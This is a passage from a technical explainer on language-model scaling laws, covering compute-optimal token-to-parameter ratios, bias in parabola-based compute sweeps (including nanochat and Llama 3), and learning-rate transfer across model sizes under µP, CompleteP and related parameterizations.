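Training on too many tokens per parameter wastes as much compute as training on too few. A team that uses 20 tokens per parameter when 10.5 would be best wastes about 3% of its compute. Even if the best ratio triples as compute grows by a factor of 100,000, a team that picks the middle of that range will be off by a factor of at most about 1.75 for any model in the ladder, which wastes about 2%.

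Loss changes little near the best ratio, so a wrong choice does little harm, but the best ratio is also hard to measure. Under the published constants, a model of 400 million parameters trained on 8 billion tokens has a reducible loss of 1.17 nats, so missing the best ratio by a factor of two adds about 0.007. Czech and colleagues examined how real sweeps scatter around their fitted curves, and they use noise of 0.01 to 0.05 in their simulations. Comparing one run at 10 tokens per parameter with one at 20 would therefore give almost no evidence about which ratio is better.

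The best model size is even harder to find with a larger compute budget, because missing it by a given factor adds a fixed share of the reducible loss, which shrinks as compute grows. *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* (2026) found that, in speech models, the loss curve around the best size flattens as compute grows over several orders of magnitude. It advises that a developer with a large budget can use much less data, or a much smaller model, and still come close to the best loss.

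### Sweeps at equal compute

An equal-compute sweep locates the valley by training models on both sides of it, at each of several budgets. The small models have too few parameters and the large ones too little training, so the final loss plotted against ln N dips in the middle. A team fits each budget's losses with a parabola,

L = p·(ln N)² + q·ln N + r

whose lowest point is at ln N = −q/(2p). This gives one best size for each budget. A straight line through the logarithms of those sizes against the logarithm of compute then has slope a, where N∗ ∝ C^a. A slope of 0.5 means a constant ratio, and the ratio itself is C/(6N∗²). Because N∗ is squared, a best size that comes out 20% too small gives a ratio 56% too high.

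Czech and colleagues say this method is the most widely adopted of the 2022 study's three, and list DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon among its users. It requires fitting only parabolas and a straight line, while fitting the whole loss surface requires a nonlinear optimizer that can stall or converge to a poor solution.

Karpathy used it for nanochat. The project's *Scaling laws* documentation page lists seven depths, up to 20 layers, for each of the four budgets. The 28 runs total about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. At the speed of the 24-layer run described earlier, the sweep would take about nine hours and cost a little over $200.

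Blockchain.News' *Karpathy Reveals nanochat Scaling-Law Breakthrough* (2026), a summary of Karpathy's post of 7 January, reports the first result, in which the exponents on parameters and tokens were both close to 0.5 and the ratio of tokens to parameters was about 8 at every budget. The nanochat documentation now gives a ratio of 10.5, but since late January nanochat has counted only scaling parameters. A plain 12-layer model with 8 tokens per total parameter has 9.8 tokens per scaling parameter, and a 20-layer one has 8.8. So the new count could explain a good part of the change from 8 to 10.5.

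The scaling and total parameter counts differ much more on the full architecture, which includes value embeddings. By the parameter counts jkminder lists, a ladder at 10.5 tokens per scaling parameter has only 4.0, 4.6 and 5.1 tokens per total parameter at depths 12, 16 and 20.

The explanations of why nanochat's ratio is below 20 are less convincing than the measurement itself. The documentation says in one place that small models benefit from more data per parameter, which would raise the ratio, and in another that they need less. Wang's *nanochat* assumes that the published law gives a ratio of 20 at 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOPs and extrapolates down to about 8 at nanochat's scale. The law's published constants give 78 to 98 at the larger scale and 26 to 32 at nanochat's, so the law does not predict a ratio below 20 for nanochat.

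nanochat also departs from its own optimum when it suits the purpose. Wang notes that the speedrun, a 24-layer run meant to match GPT-2's benchmark score in the shortest time, uses a ratio of 8 instead of 10.5. By the cosh formula, this wastes less than 1% of the compute.

### How the parabola misleads

A parabola is symmetric about its lowest point, but the valley in a sweep is symmetric only if α = β. Czech and colleagues tested how this mismatch affects the parabola fit, using noise-free losses generated from formulas so that they knew the true optimum exactly. The test covered five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ FLOPs, with 15 model sizes at each. When the surface was symmetric, with both exponents at 0.31, and every grid of sizes was centred on the true optimum, the fit recovered the right answer to many decimal places.

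Next they used the published Chinchilla constants and changed nothing else. The growth exponent was still right, but the token counts were wrong by a constant factor. Because α is larger than β, the loss rises faster towards small models than towards large ones. A parabola is symmetric, so its minimum shifts towards the larger models, giving too large a model and too few tokens. The size of the shift depends on the exponents and the grid but not on compute, so the estimates are off by the same factor at every budget and the growth exponent is unaffected.

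The method's error grows with the range of model sizes in the grid. When the sizes ran from half to twice the true optimum, the method underestimated the optimal number of tokens by 0.3%, and when they ran from a sixteenth to sixteen times the optimum, by 5%. On a more asymmetric loss surface, with α three times β, the errors were 1.7% and 23%. Czech and colleagues consider that surface extreme but realistic, since several published fits have exponents that differ by a factor of two or three. For text, β is usually larger than α, so the method overestimates the number of tokens instead.

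Grids in real sweeps are also off centre, because nobody knows the optimum before running the sweep. When Czech and colleagues centred every grid on the symmetric surface at three times the best token count, the method overestimated that count at every budget. The error was largest for narrow grids, because few of their points lay near the true optimum. Widening the grid therefore reduces this error but increases the other error.

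Errors are larger when the centre of the grid drifts away from the true optimum as compute increases. If the grid is centred on the optimum at the smallest budget but is off by a factor of three at the largest, the error no longer cancels out of the slope, and it grows as a team extrapolates further. With drift on the lopsided surface, the error in tokens at 10²⁴ FLOPs reached about 35% even for the narrowest grid.

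nanochat's sweep has this kind of drift. It uses the same seven depths at every budget, so the middle of the grid is always at about 135 million scaling parameters. At 10.5 tokens per parameter, the best size is about 126 million at the smallest budget and about 400 million at the largest, which is three times the middle of the grid. On a noise-free symmetric surface, this would inflate the ratio at the largest budget by less than 10%. With real noise the more serious problem is that only the 20-layer model is larger than the best size there, so a single run determines the right-hand side of the parabola. Adding depths of 24 and 28 at the larger budgets would fix this at little extra cost.

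Czech and colleagues also compared methods on noisy data with a symmetric surface and perfectly centred grids, where the parabola method has no bias. Its exponents still had about eight times the variance of those from fitting the whole surface at once. Czech and colleagues recommend the whole-surface fit, using an algorithm that makes it stable.

### What the bias cost Llama 3

Meta used an equal-compute sweep to plan its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to train. According to the online tutorial *Scaling laws*, Meta calculated that the optimal model for that amount of compute would have 402 billion parameters and train on 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter.

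Czech and colleagues extracted the losses from the plot in Meta's paper. Their parabola fits gave tokens growing as C^0.537, the same exponent Meta reported, so the extraction was probably accurate. They then fitted the full three-term law to the same points and extrapolated both fits to Llama 3's compute budget. The parabola method overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60% relative to the full fit. Correcting Meta's figures by that amount gives a model of about 640 billion parameters trained on about 10 trillion tokens, or 16 tokens per parameter.

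They estimated the cost of the error by calculating how much less compute a perfectly allocated run would need to reach the same loss. The error wasted 6.5% of the budget, or $1.4 million at $2 per H100 hour, with a 90% interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million. The cosh formula gives nearly the same figure, 6.6% at α = 0.31, for a run with 1.6 times too many tokens and a model 1.6 times too small, which makes its ratio of tokens to parameters 2.6 times too high.

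Asymmetry explains little of the Llama 3 error, because the fitted exponents are nearly equal. When Czech and colleagues simulated a sweep on the Llama 3 surface with drifting grids, the waste was only 0.2%, so the real sweep must have had worse problems. Their filtering experiment suggests that these were points far off centre and budgets where the valley was barely curved, because removing those points and budgets entirely brought the parabola method and the full fit to almost the same answer. On the Chinchilla data, the same filters reduced the waste from 37.9% to 12.5%.

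The 60% figure holds only if the three-term law is right, because the comparison treats the full fit as the truth. Czech and colleagues state this assumption. Any formula is less reliable when extrapolated from the sweep to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, and the true optimum for Llama 3 remains unknown. In any case, missing the best ratio by a factor of 2.6 wastes only about as much as a small change in the training recipe could recover.

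### Why measured ratios disagree

The formula for k∗ explains much of the spread in published ratios. It raises B/A to the power 2/(α+β), which is about 3.2 for the Chinchilla constants. A change to the recipe that cuts A by 10% therefore raises the best ratio by 40%, and one that cuts B by 10% lowers it by 29%. If both exponents are 1/3, as *Neural Scaling Universality* argues, the best ratio varies with the cube of B/A, so a 26% increase in B/A doubles it. Any improvement in architecture, data or optimizer moves the optimum unless it reduces both terms by the same proportion.

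Much of the disagreement over the best ratio of data to parameters comes from counting data in tokens, which vary in length. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained 988 models of 50 million to 6.7 billion parameters, using 5 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The models group raw bytes into segments internally, so the researchers could vary the average segment length from 1 to 12 bytes without changing the number of parameters. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, loss was lowest at about 60 bytes of text per parameter, regardless of segment length. In tokens, this is 60 per parameter at one byte per token, 13 at the 4.57 bytes of Llama 3's tokenizer, and 5 at 12 bytes. Another 320 models with ordinary tokenizers followed the same trend.

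Limisiewicz and colleagues advise a team that changes tokenizers to keep the same ratio of bytes to parameters. They found that the best ratio also changes little with compute, falling by about 11% for each tenfold increase. However, they trained all their models with the same learning rate and batch size, which cannot suit a 50-million-parameter model and a 6.7-billion-parameter one equally well.

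The learning-rate schedule can also shift the exponents. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a recurrent architecture that carries a running memory through the text. The optimal ratio of tokens to parameters was higher for transformers than for xLSTM, and it fell for both as models grew. The paper attributes the difference from Hoffmann and colleagues' results to how the learning rate decayed, citing earlier work that reproduced the Chinchilla exponents only by using one fixed learning rate for the whole sweep.

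Estimates for other kinds of models are further from the usual ratio. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) tested nine compute budgets for models that fill in masked text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. For 1.1 × 10²³ FLOPs, it recommends 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens, a ratio of 80. LLaDA, an earlier diffusion model, used the same budget to train 8 billion parameters on 2.3 trillion tokens, a ratio of about 290. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) studies networks whose units exchange discrete pulses. It estimates that the optimum for 10²⁰ FLOPs is 2.44 billion parameters and 7.1 billion tokens, or fewer than three tokens per parameter. It reports results for three ways of counting parameters, because the choice changes both the exponent and the ratio.

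The best ratio depends on the kind of token. *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* found a best ratio of 245 speech tokens per parameter at 10²¹ FLOPs. About 20 speech tokens carry as much information as one text token, so this is equivalent to about 12 text tokens per parameter. For molecules written as text, *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026) found that the best ratio changed with compute differently for each notation.

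In mixture-of-experts models, if adding experts reduces the loss from finite size, the best number of tokens per active parameter should rise, while the best number per total parameter can fall sharply because the total has grown. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) notes that a 2024 study of these models recommends 0.12 to 0.68 tokens per parameter, although its own runs used between 7.57 and 488. A scaling law is weak evidence about an optimum far outside the range of ratios used to fit it.

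Even with identical runs, the choice of formula can change the answer. Videau and colleagues replace the sum in the three-term law with a coupled version:

L = E + (A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β))^κ

When κ = 1, the coupled law is the same as the original law. Raising the bracket to a positive power does not move its minimum, so the formula for the best ratio stays the same, but the fitted values of A, B, α and β change, and the ratio changes with them. Both laws were fitted to 302 of Farseer's runs and extrapolated to the largest budgets. The best ratios under the two laws came to differ by a factor of 100 according to the main text, or more than 10 according to the appendix. The coupled law followed the measured optimum more closely.

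*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) ran a similar check with a law that treats batch size and the number of steps as separate variables. When the law was reduced to the Chinchilla form, its prediction of the best model size agreed with that of a direct fit only over a narrow range of compute. The paper concludes that its law is not the most reliable tool for dividing compute between parameters and tokens.

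A ratio copied from another project may be wrong for the new models, though the error usually wastes little compute. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) sets its reference training length at 20 tokens per parameter but notes that the rule came from a different model family, optimizer, tokenizer and data mixture. It measures every run against one curve fitted to its own models trained without repeated data, and compares each repeated-data run with a baseline of the same size and training length. A team that wants a better ratio for its own recipe needs a sweep. If the sweep places its models within a factor of two of the optimum, they waste only about 4% of the compute.

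### Training far past the optimum

Developers who overtrain a model to make it cheaper to run can far exceed the optimal ratio. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model near the optimum it had calculated, but trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter, which is more than 90 times the Chinchilla ratio.

The equal-exponent law gives a rough estimate of the extra training compute that choice required. With a best ratio of 20 tokens per parameter and α = 0.31, a compute-optimal model with the same loss would have had about 37 billion parameters and 740 billion training tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model used about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, 4.4 times as much as that larger model would have needed. At 2 FLOPs per parameter for each forward pass, the smaller model saves about 5.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs on every token it processes. These savings offset its extra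 training compute, about 5.6 × 10²³ FLOPs, after roughly 10 trillion tokens of use, which is less text than it was trained on.

Popular models easily pass the break-even point, and the smaller model also fits on cheaper hardware and responds faster. The break-even point is uncertain because the calculation applies the law to a ratio where it is least accurate. Videau and colleagues found that errors in the additive law reach several percent of the loss where parameters and tokens are most out of balance, and a 1% error in the loss corresponds to a large error in compute. The general conclusion would still hold if the break-even point were several times higher.

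A team that plans to overtrain its production models must decide whether to overtrain its ladder too. A ladder at 10 or 20 tokens per parameter uses the least compute to reach a given loss at each rung, and it suits the largest models. At those ratios, finite size and finite training contribute about equally to the loss, whereas a model at 1,875 tokens per parameter has almost eliminated the loss from finite training. Under the assumptions above, about 80% of the 8-billion-parameter model's reducible loss comes from its size. A change that mostly improves learning from limited data would therefore look valuable on the ladder but do little for that model.

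## Carrying the learning rate from small models to larger ones

A curve fitted to a ladder measures the effect of size only if every model on it trained at close to its own best learning rate. In an ordinary transformer, the best rate falls as the width grows, so copying the smallest model's tuned rate to the larger models handicaps them more and more as they get wider.

### Why one rate cannot serve every rung

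In *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, Lingle (2024) trained 24-layer transformers of three widths with ordinary initialization and the same learning rate for all parameters. The table gives the validation loss in nats per token at three of the five learning rates.

| Width | Rate 0.00098 | Rate 0.0039 | Rate 0.0156 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3.841 | 3.757 | **3.706** |
| 512 | 3.013 | **2.967** | 2.987 |
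| 2,048 | **2.738** | 2.902 | 7.247 |

The best learning rate fell by a factor of four each time the width quadrupled. The widest model's best rate was the lowest in the sweep, so its true optimum may be lower still. Using the smallest model's best rate at width 512 would have raised the loss by only 0.02 nats, which is easy to overlook, but the same rate ruined the run at width 2,048.

Extrapolating a formula for the best learning rate is risky too. In *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?*, Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues (2026) tested a formula that other researchers had fitted to models of 59 million to 1 billion parameters. On models of 0.25 to 2 million parameters, its rates were typically four times too high.

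Tuning the learning rate separately at every rung would avoid the problem, but trying five rates at each size in the five-rung ladder described earlier would take five times the compute, mostly for the largest model. Five runs of the smallest model take about 1.5% of the compute of the ladder with one run per size. The aim is therefore to tune the smallest model and derive the other learning rates by rule.

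### How µP rescales a transformer

Such a set of rules is called a parameterization. The best known is the maximal update parameterization, or µP, which *Tensor Programs V* (2022) worked out for Adam. It is designed to make one training step change the network's activations by the same amount at any width. The rules for each weight matrix depend on its position in the network.

**Hidden matrices** have input and output sizes that both grow with the model's width. They include the four attention matrices and the two feed-forward ones. Each output of such a matrix is a sum of n products, where n is the width. At the start the weights are random, so the products partly cancel and the sum grows only as √n. Ordinary initialization offsets that growth by giving the weights a variance of 1/n. Each training update lines up with the inputs that produced it, so the changes to the products add up instead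 of cancelling, and their sum grows as n. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η, regardless of the gradient's size, so one step changes the output by about η × n. To keep that change constant as the width grows, η must shrink as 1/n.

**Input weights**, mainly the embedding table, map an input of fixed size to a vector whose length is the model's width. Looking up a token's vector involves no sum over the width, and one training step changes each of its entries by about η at any width, so the learning rate stays constant as the width grows. Bias vectors and the gains in normalization layers follow the same rule.

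**The output head** maps a vector of width n to a score for each token in the vocabulary. Each score is a sum of n products, so the effect of the head's updates grows with n, as it does for the hidden matrices. µP divides the scores by the factor by which the width has grown.

Attention compares a query vector with a key vector by summing d products, where d is the size of the attention head. Ordinary transformers divide the sum by √d, which is right while queries and keys are uncorrelated. Training makes them correlated, and the sum then grows in proportion to d, so µP divides by d.

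With m for the width divided by the width of the tuned model, the rules are:

| Part of the model | Initial variance | Adam learning rate | Change in the forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, biases, normalization gains | constant | η | none |
| Hidden matrices | ÷ m | η ÷ m | none |
| Output head | constant | η | divide the scores by m |
| Attention scores | n/a | n/a | divide by d, not √d |

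With ordinary initialization, the hidden variance matches this table, but every parameter has the same learning rate η and the output has no divisor. Lowering η as the model widens does not fix this, because a rate low enough for the hidden matrices is too low for the embeddings, which would barely learn in a very wide model. For this reason, *Tensor Programs V* predicts that a wide µP model will outperform an ordinary one even when the ordinary one uses its best single rate.

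An equivalent version drops the divisor on the output. It divides the head's initial variance by m² and its learning rate by m.

### From width 256 to width 1,024

Suppose a sweep at width 256 finds a best learning rate of 0.004, and the next model also has eight layers but a width of 1,024, so m = 4.

- The hidden matrices start with a variance of 1/1,024 instead of 1/256 and train at a rate of 0.001.
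- The embeddings keep their initial variance and the rate of 0.004.
- The output head keeps the variance it had at width 256 and its rate of 0.004, and the model divides its scores by 4.
- If the number of heads stays at four, each grows from 64 to 256 dimensions. Attention divided by √64 = 8 in the small model. Under µP it divides by 32 in the large one, where the ordinary rule would give √256 = 16. If the heads stay at 64 dimensions and their number rises to 16, nothing changes.

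Each hidden output now sums four times as many products, and each product changes a quarter as much per step, so the total change stays the same. If the wide model had used a learning rate of 0.004 everywhere, its hidden layers would have changed four times too much at every step.

Excluding the vocabulary tables, the model of width 1,024 has 101 million parameters, 16 times as many as the 6.3 million at width 256. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, training it takes 256 times the compute, so five tuning runs at width 256 use about 2% of the compute of a single run at width 1,024. µP alone is not enough, because its rules cover only the change in width and the larger model also trains on 16 times as many tokens.

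### How well µP transfers

The best-known early test of µP used a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Its settings were tuned on a model of about 40 million parameters, with the same depth but a width of 256 instead of 4,096. The search took 350 runs of 4 billion tokens and 117 runs of 16 billion, together about 7% of the compute needed to train the large model. With the copied settings, the large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings, and it matched the published 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most benchmarks.

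That comparison did not isolate the effect of µP. The rerun mistakenly used a different way of encoding token positions. The µP model also trained at higher numerical precision, after repeated failures at the lower one, and followed a different learning-rate schedule. No one swept the learning rate at 6.7 billion parameters, so the test showed that the copied settings were good but not whether they were the best.

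Lingle tested three base learning rates at every model size from 2 million to 10 billion parameters, and the same rate was best throughout.

| Parameters | Base rate 2⁻⁸ | Base rate 2⁻⁶ | Base rate 2⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 3.791 | **3.766** | 3.814 |
| 40 million | 3.016 | **2.983** | 3.004 |
| 600 million | 2.513 | **2.459** | 2.466 |
| 10 billion | 2.238 | **2.167** | 2.169 |

The rates are a factor of four apart, so the sweep can miss a drift in the best rate. The penalty for the highest rate shrinks from 0.048 nats to 0.002 as the models get larger, so the optimum is probably moving upwards, and a finer sweep did show a slight drift. Keeping the rate fixed despite this drift added very little loss over a 4,000-fold range of model sizes. However, all of these models trained on about 190 billion tokens, so the ratio of tokens to parameters was not fixed. It fell from 94,000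 for the smallest model to 19 for the largest.

In smaller experiments, Lingle changed one feature at a time. The learning rate still transferred with squared and gated activation functions, a cosine schedule, attention heads that share keys and values, and batches four times larger or smaller with the rate adjusted to match. It did not transfer with trainable gains in the normalization layers. The rate found at width 128 also failed to transfer with the ordinary 1/√d attention scale or with the Lion optimizer, but averaging several seeds (and, for attention, using higher precision) restored the match. Results from the smallest model can therefore be too noisy to identify the right rate. *Tensor Programs V* recommends keeping attention heads at 32 dimensions or more in the tuned model and starting the output head and the query matrices at zero, so that random initial scores do not distort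 the small model's training.

Weight decay also interfered with carrying the learning rate to larger models. Common libraries multiply the decay by the learning rate, so µP's smaller learning rates for hidden matrices weaken the decay as the model widens. Later parameterizations compensate by multiplying the decay on those matrices by m.

### Adding depth

Most ladders, including nanochat's, grow in depth as well as width. µP has no rule for depth, so *Tensor Programs V* relied on experiments with small transformers. In those experiments, the best learning rate carried over when the number of layers changed, but the best initialization did not.

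Each block of a transformer, whether attention or feed-forward, adds its output to a running representation h of the text. Depth-aware parameterizations scale that output down:

h (after the block) = h + m_L^(−α) × block(h)

The output of each block is multiplied by m_L^(−α), where m_L is the number of layers divided by the number in the tuned model, and α lies between 0.5 and 1. The learning rate of the hidden matrices is multiplied by m_L^(α−1). The product of the two factors is 1/m_L for any α, so the combined updates to all the blocks move the representation by the same amount at any depth. Going from 2 layers to 32, α = 0.5 divides both the block's output and its learning rate by 4, while α = 1 divides the output by 16 and leaves the learning rate unchanged.

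Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue for α = 1 in *Don't be lazy* and call the result CompleteP. In a block that multiplies two matrices, an update changes the output through each matrix separately and through both changes together. In a network of L layers, the separate effects have size 1/L for any α, while the joint effect has size L^(α−2), which equals 1/L only when α = 1. At α = 0.5, the joint effect shrinks relative to the separate ones as 1/√L, so its relative size is eight times smaller at 128 layers than at 2. Deep blocks then behave almost like linear functions of their weights, which wastes some of the benefit of depth. Because the balance between the joint and separate effects changes with depth, settings tuned on a shallow model are unlikely to suit a deep one.

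Their experiments fit this account. They trained models of 2 to 128 layers on 300 million tokens each, with no weight decay. The best learning rate shifted with depth under ordinary initialization, µP and α = 0.5, and only CompleteP kept it stable. When they trained at 20 tokens per parameter and adjusted batch size and weight decay, the loss depended less on the learning rate under every method, but CompleteP still gave the lowest loss.

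The CompleteP paper compared combinations of depth and width at three model sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters excluding embeddings. At the largest size, the best model had 32 layers of width 1,984 and reached a loss of 2.286 with CompleteP, against 2.302 with µP. By the paper's fitted curve, this saves 11.8% of the compute. With 179 layers of width 832, the loss was 2.330 with CompleteP and 2.386 with µP, a saving of 34.4%.

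The 11.8% figure is uncertain because it comes from a loss gap of 0.016 nats, about the size of the scatter that Czech and colleagues assumed for real sweeps, and from a loss-to-compute curve with only three points. But CompleteP beat µP at every size, and also in runs at 200 tokens per parameter, so its advantage is probably real. CompleteP is also less sensitive to model shape. At 1.5 billion parameters, it stays within 1% of the best loss when the model's width is only 12 times its depth, whereas µP needs a ratio of about 39.

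### Batch size, training length and separate modules

On a ladder at a fixed ratio, a larger model also trains on more tokens, often in larger batches. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, extended CompleteP to both. The work comes from Apple, and its authors call their version Complete(d)P. They treat training as a noisy process that runs for a certain amount of "time", where each step advances the clock by the square of the learning rate. A longer run should cover the same total time with less noise. If the batch grows by a factor m_B and the training length by m_D, then the rules for AdamW are:

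- Multiply every learning rate, and the weight decay, by √(m_B ÷ m_D).
- Multiply 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ by m_B ÷ m_D. These set how quickly Adam's running averages forget old gradients.

The number of steps grows by a factor of m_D ÷ m_B, so the product of the number of steps and the squared rate stays constant. In the example above, the model of width 1,024 trains on 16 times as many tokens. If its batch size stays the same, all its rates fall by a further factor of four, to 0.00025 for the hidden matrices and 0.001 for the rest. If the batch also grows 16-fold, the number of steps is unchanged and the rates need no further correction.

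In Mlodozeniec and colleagues' experiments, with three seeds per setting, the best learning rate was almost exactly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps when the batch size was constant. In the 2022 GPT-3 test, settings from runs of 4 and 16 billion tokens agreed, so the researchers assumed that training length hardly mattered and used those settings for a run of 300 billion. By the square-root rule, going from 16 to 300 billion tokens at one batch size calls for a rate about four times lower. The test's good result is therefore weak evidence that its rate was optimal.

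They also tuned 13 types of module separately, each with its own learning rate, weight decay and other settings. On a model of 50 million parameters trained on 1.6 billion tokens, the best shared settings needed 2.3 times as much training to match the separate ones. The team then used the separate settings, without retuning, on a model of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 26 billion tokens, which takes about 420 times the compute. The separate settings still beat the shared ones, but the speed-up was 27%, much less than on the small model. The team does not know whether its rules for transferring settings are imperfect or large models benefit less from separate tuning.

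The Apple group disagrees with Dey and colleagues about α. In its runs, the best learning rate transferred across depth at both 0.5 and 1, and α = 0.5 gave a slightly lower loss for the largest model. The Apple models normalize queries and keys, which makes training more stable, but removing that normalization did not reproduce the failure that Dey and colleagues saw at α = 0.5. Another possible cause is ε, a small constant that Adam adds to its denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The public code for CompleteP used the same ε for every weight, contrary to the paper's advice, and the CompleteP team has since corrected both code and paper. α = 1 is the safer choice for a new ladder because both groups found that the learning rate transfers there.

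The Complete(d)P experiments use only one dataset and one cosine schedule, and the rule for training length may change with the schedule. In a search of 4,842 stepwise schedules at each of five training lengths, the best schedule for a short run was never the opening part of the best schedule for a longer run.

### Rival rules and other optimizers

µP is not the only parameterization that transfers. Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, trained tens of thousands of models with 9.9 million to 26.8 billion parameters, all with eight layers and 50,000 steps. With Adam, the best recipe kept ordinary initialization and gave each type of layer its own rate, constant for the embeddings and proportional to 1/n for the hidden matrices and the output head. It beat µP.

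The two recipes are similar. In the version of µP without an output divisor, the learning rates are the same, and the difference is that µP starts the output head with much smaller weights. Lingle found that µP's rates still transfer when the head has its ordinary initialization. Together, the two studies suggest that transfer depends mostly on the separate learning rates.

µP shrinks the head's initial weights because its theory assumes that changes in the lower layers will line up fully with them. Everett and colleagues measured how strongly weights and activations line up during training, on a scale from 0.5 for not at all to 1 for completely. The hidden feed-forward layers stayed below 0.8, and so did the output head under ordinary initialization. The theory was therefore more cautious than it needed to be.

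Their exponents describe how the learning rate should change with width and are separate from the exponents of the loss curve. They add that training for a compute-optimal length instead of a fixed number of steps probably requires the learning rate to fall faster with width, which agrees with the square-root rule for training length.

It is less clear whether a better recipe changes the slope of the loss curve. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Kumar et al., 2026) proposes that it does not, at least for optimizers. In its law, all optimizers share A, B, E, α and β, and each one only multiplies N and D by its own constants, as if it made the model or the dataset somewhat larger. One reason for sharing these parameters is that A and α can trade off against each other in a fit, as can B and β. If parameterizations also share the same exponents, a correct transfer rule moves the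 curve without changing them, and an apparent change of exponent may mean that one recipe's learning rates are drifting away from their optimum.

The 1/n rule for hidden matrices applies to Adam. Some other optimizers scale each update to the magnitude of the weight matrix, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. An n × n matrix whose entries have variance 1/n has a magnitude of √n. An update of that size, spread over n² entries, changes each weight by about 1/√n, so the learning rate needs to fall only as 1/√n. *Tensor Programs V* suggests that this may be why Google could train its T5 models, from 220 million to 11 billion parameters, with fixed settings under such an optimizer, while GPT-3 under Adam needed lower learning rates at larger sizes. Marin combines its norm-preserving version of Adam with a rule in the style of Complete(d)P, but scales the learning rate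 with training length to the power −0.3 instead of −0.5.

Muon evens out its updates across directions, so one step changes a vector by roughly the learning rate times the vector's length, whatever the width. By the same reasoning as above, its learning rate should need no correction for width, and nanochat applies none to the matrices it trains with Muon.

There is less agreement on how the learning rate should change with training length. Going from 12 to 26 layers, nanochat raises the rate by 41%, whereas Complete(d)P's rule for batch size and training length would halve it. That rule comes from a theory of AdamW and may not apply to Muon, so a team using Muon has to test the rate at several model sizes.

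### Coordinate checks, and how a failed transfer looks

A wrong scaling factor in one layer can keep the learning rate from transferring between widths, even though the models still train. A coordinate check catches many such errors with very little compute. Researchers build the model at several widths, train each version for a few steps, and record the typical size of the entries in every activation vector. If the implementation is correct, these sizes stay flat as the width grows. If they rise or fall with width, the trend points to the layer with the wrong scaling.

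*Tensor Programs V* demonstrated the check with four steps of Adam. The output and attention scores grew with width under ordinary initialization but stayed level under µP. The check can catch small mistakes. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that a minor error in CompleteP's original rules, the wrong scaling of ε for the embeddings, made the check fail.

A passed check shows that the code implements the rules, but the best learning rate may still change with model size. A short sweep at two or three sizes, ideally including one of the larger ones, can test this. How much the copied rate raises the loss matters more than where the minimum lies, because the loss curve can be flat near the optimum. In Lingle's 10-billion-parameter runs, a fourfold change in the rate raised the loss by 0.002 nats.

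If the learning rate transfers poorly, the larger models in the ladder do worse than expected from the smaller ones, which flattens the scaling curve. With the Chinchilla constants, going from 400 to 800 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter lowers the reducible loss from 1.18 to 0.95. If a poor learning rate raises the larger model's loss by 0.03 nats, the apparent exponent on compute drops from 0.152 to 0.130. Extending the line through those two models to 1,000 times the compute then overestimates the loss by about 0.07 nats, more than double the original error. If the fit also estimates the loss floor, the error may instead make that estimate too high. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared ladders with and without their rule for training length, the fit without it had the higher floor.

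Flattening alone does not identify the cause, since bad data or numerical faults can also produce it. Training curves give more detail. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divided each run's training loss by its final value and plotted it against the fraction of training completed. With µP, models of different sizes trace nearly the same curve if they share a learning-rate schedule, a ratio of tokens to parameters, and a value of B ÷ (η × λ × D), which nanochat's weight-decay rule also holds constant. The researchers used this to monitor Celerity, a family of models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters, trained with CompleteP at 20, 80 and 234 tokens per parameter. A numerical fault caused one run of 1.8 billion parameters to leave the shared curve well before its raw loss began to rise, which happened only after 90% of training.

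A model can depart from the shared curve even when its learning rate is right. At 20 tokens per parameter, the Celerity curves differed slightly at the start, which the team attributes to warm-ups that took up different shares of each run. At 234 tokens per parameter, the larger models drifted from the curve near the end because their training loss fell unusually fast, while their held-out loss stayed on forecast. A team can check the learning rate by rerunning the suspect size at half and double the rate. If neither run improves the loss, something else caused the departure.

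## Scaling batch size, learning rate and weight decay with training length

On a ladder with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a model with ten times the parameters trains on ten times the tokens. µP and CompleteP correct the learning rate for the model's size, but the longer run usually also needs a larger batch and less weight decay, and the best learning rate shifts with both. Several groups have published formulas for these settings, with widely different exponents.

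### Gradient noise and the best batch size

The gradient from one batch is only an estimate of the gradient over all text, and its error is called gradient noise. Averaging over four times as many tokens halves the noise. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018) defines the gradient noise scale as the variance of the gradient between samples divided by the squared length of the true gradient. This is roughly the batch size at which the noise is as large as the true gradient. Below that size, a larger batch gives a better direction, and the optimizer can take larger steps. Far above it, the direction is already accurate and extra tokens improve it little.

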